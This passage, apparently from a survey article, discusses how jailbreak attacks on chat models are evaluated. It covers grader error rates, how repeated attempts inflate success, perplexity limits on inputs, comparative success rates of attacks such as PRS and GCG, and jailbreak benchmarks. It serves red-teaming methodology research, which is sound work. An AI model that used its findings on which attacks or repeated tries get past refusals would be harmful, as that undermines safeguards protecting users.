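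The two findings are compatible because false positives matter most when an attack usually fails. If 5% of all responses are harmful, a grader with those error rates would correctly flag 0.05 × 0.82 = 4.1% of responses and wrongly flag 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%, so nearly half of its flags would be false even though it classified about 95% of responses correctly.

Graders can also miss harmful answers, which makes a model look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful answers by as much as 24 percentage points.

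### Unequal numbers of attempts

A classifier normally gives the same prediction each time it receives the same text. A chat model can give a different answer, so an attacker may succeed just by trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 98% with 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack generated 392 responses for each request and selected the one most likely to succeed, while the older attack generated only one final response. The comparison doesn't show which attack would have had the higher success rate if both had generated the same number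 of responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating unmodified requests up to 50 times gave a success rate of 83% on one model, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but repetition is a baseline that a new attack ought to beat.

Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. TextAttack avoids the equivalent problem by skipping texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

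More attempts also give a lenient grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 98% of the time. An evaluation that counts any flagged answer as a success could then report a success rate near 100% for an attack that never worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

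### A common limit on the input

Boreiko and colleagues come closest to what Morris and colleagues did for synonym attacks, because they adapted different attacks to one shared constraint. Their constraint is a limit on how unnatural the input may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens of text and used the counts to estimate P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁), the probability of each token given the one before it. An eight-token stretch contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

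(the product of 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) over the seven pairs)^(1/7)

Rare pairs raise the perplexity. The constraint rejects an input if any eight-token stretch has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues also tested all the attacks against the same safety instructions and measured each attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

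They tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. The table gives average success rates without the limit and after they adapted each attack to it.

| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The ranking stayed the same, so unnatural text alone doesn't explain the lead of PRS and GCG. Without the adaptation, the limit would have blocked nearly all of PRS and GCG's successes and made the other three look stronger. A fair test has to let each search look for texts that meet the limit, instead of applying the limit only to the final output.

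The small drops depend on a lenient limit. On one model, Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS attack succeeded on 62% of the first 50 requests, but it had difficulty reaching 25% under a stricter limit that let through only 95% of ordinary text. As with TextFooler and TFAdjusted, the choice of threshold strongly affects the result. The rule also works poorly outside English. It rejected 0.3% of the original requests but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones, although it accepted all the Chinese ones.

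Counting computation didn't make the budgets equal, because the attacks had different stopping rules. A tight fixed budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2's own perplexity estimates for the limit, PRS needed about 4.5 times as much computation but still succeeded on 62% of requests, and the defence blocked no more attacks in the end.

### Toolkits and standards since 2025

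*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolkit that does for chat models some of what TextAttack did for classifiers. It has separate modules for datasets, models, attacks and evaluation, and includes 12 attacks. A companion package, JudgeZoo, reproduces 13 graders and warns users if their settings differ from those in the original work.

The toolkit records queries, running time and FLOPs, and it counts those used to find an input separately from those used to generate answers to it. Researchers can therefore compare attacks that use equal resources, but they still have to choose which of these measures to hold equal. Fixing tokenization errors in earlier code raised success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, model weights and data. A difference of that size between two papers' results could therefore be due to a bug.

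None of the four modules handles constraints. *AdversariaLLM* argues that the pixel-change limits used in image attacks have no natural equivalent for chat models, because realistic attackers can write almost anything. As in OpenAttack, each attack contains its own search method and way of changing the input, so a user can't easily replace only the search method.

The newest shared standard mainly compares models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then altered by known jailbreaks. The benchmark covers 11 categories of harm and grades answers to both versions by the same rules. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the rise in the share of unsafe answers when the requests are jailbroken.

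On average, unsafe answers rose about 7.6 points under attack, from 11.1% to 18.7%. The three smallest systems had an average rise of about 21 points, so if all eight count equally, the other five averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. Grading errors could also explain the drop.

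Maple and colleagues found that their graders tended to label safe answers unsafe. The paired design removes part of this error. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, subtracting one success rate from the other gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

If a grader has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varied with the attack and the model. When it does, comparing the measured scores could also create a gap or hide one.

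To avoid helping attackers, MLCommons doesn't publish the jailbreak prompts or the code that produces them. Approved auditors can examine the evidence, but other researchers can't check how strictly each attack followed the same rules, which they can do with TextAttack by reading its source code.

### Where the parallel fails

Unlike a synonym attack, a jailbreak doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the input. The attacker wants a harmful answer to the original request, and the input that produces it may look nothing like that request. This resembles the stolen phone case in Gilmer and colleagues' list, where the attacker may submit anything. A limit on unnatural text may describe a filter the attacker has to get past, but a jailbreak can be valid without such a limit.

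The main uncertainty therefore moves from the constraints to the goal function. Software can easily check whether a classifier's label has changed, but not whether a chat model's answer fulfils a harmful request. Stricter constraints on the input don't prevent a grader from counting useless answers as successful attacks.

Separating the search from the allowed changes is also harder for jailbreaks. Yoo and colleagues could give ten search methods the same synonyms and constraints because all ten changed individual words. Jailbreaks may have no common set of changes to search. Researchers can still give them the same requests, grader, access and budget, but a difference in success will then reflect each attack's whole way of producing inputs, not just its search.
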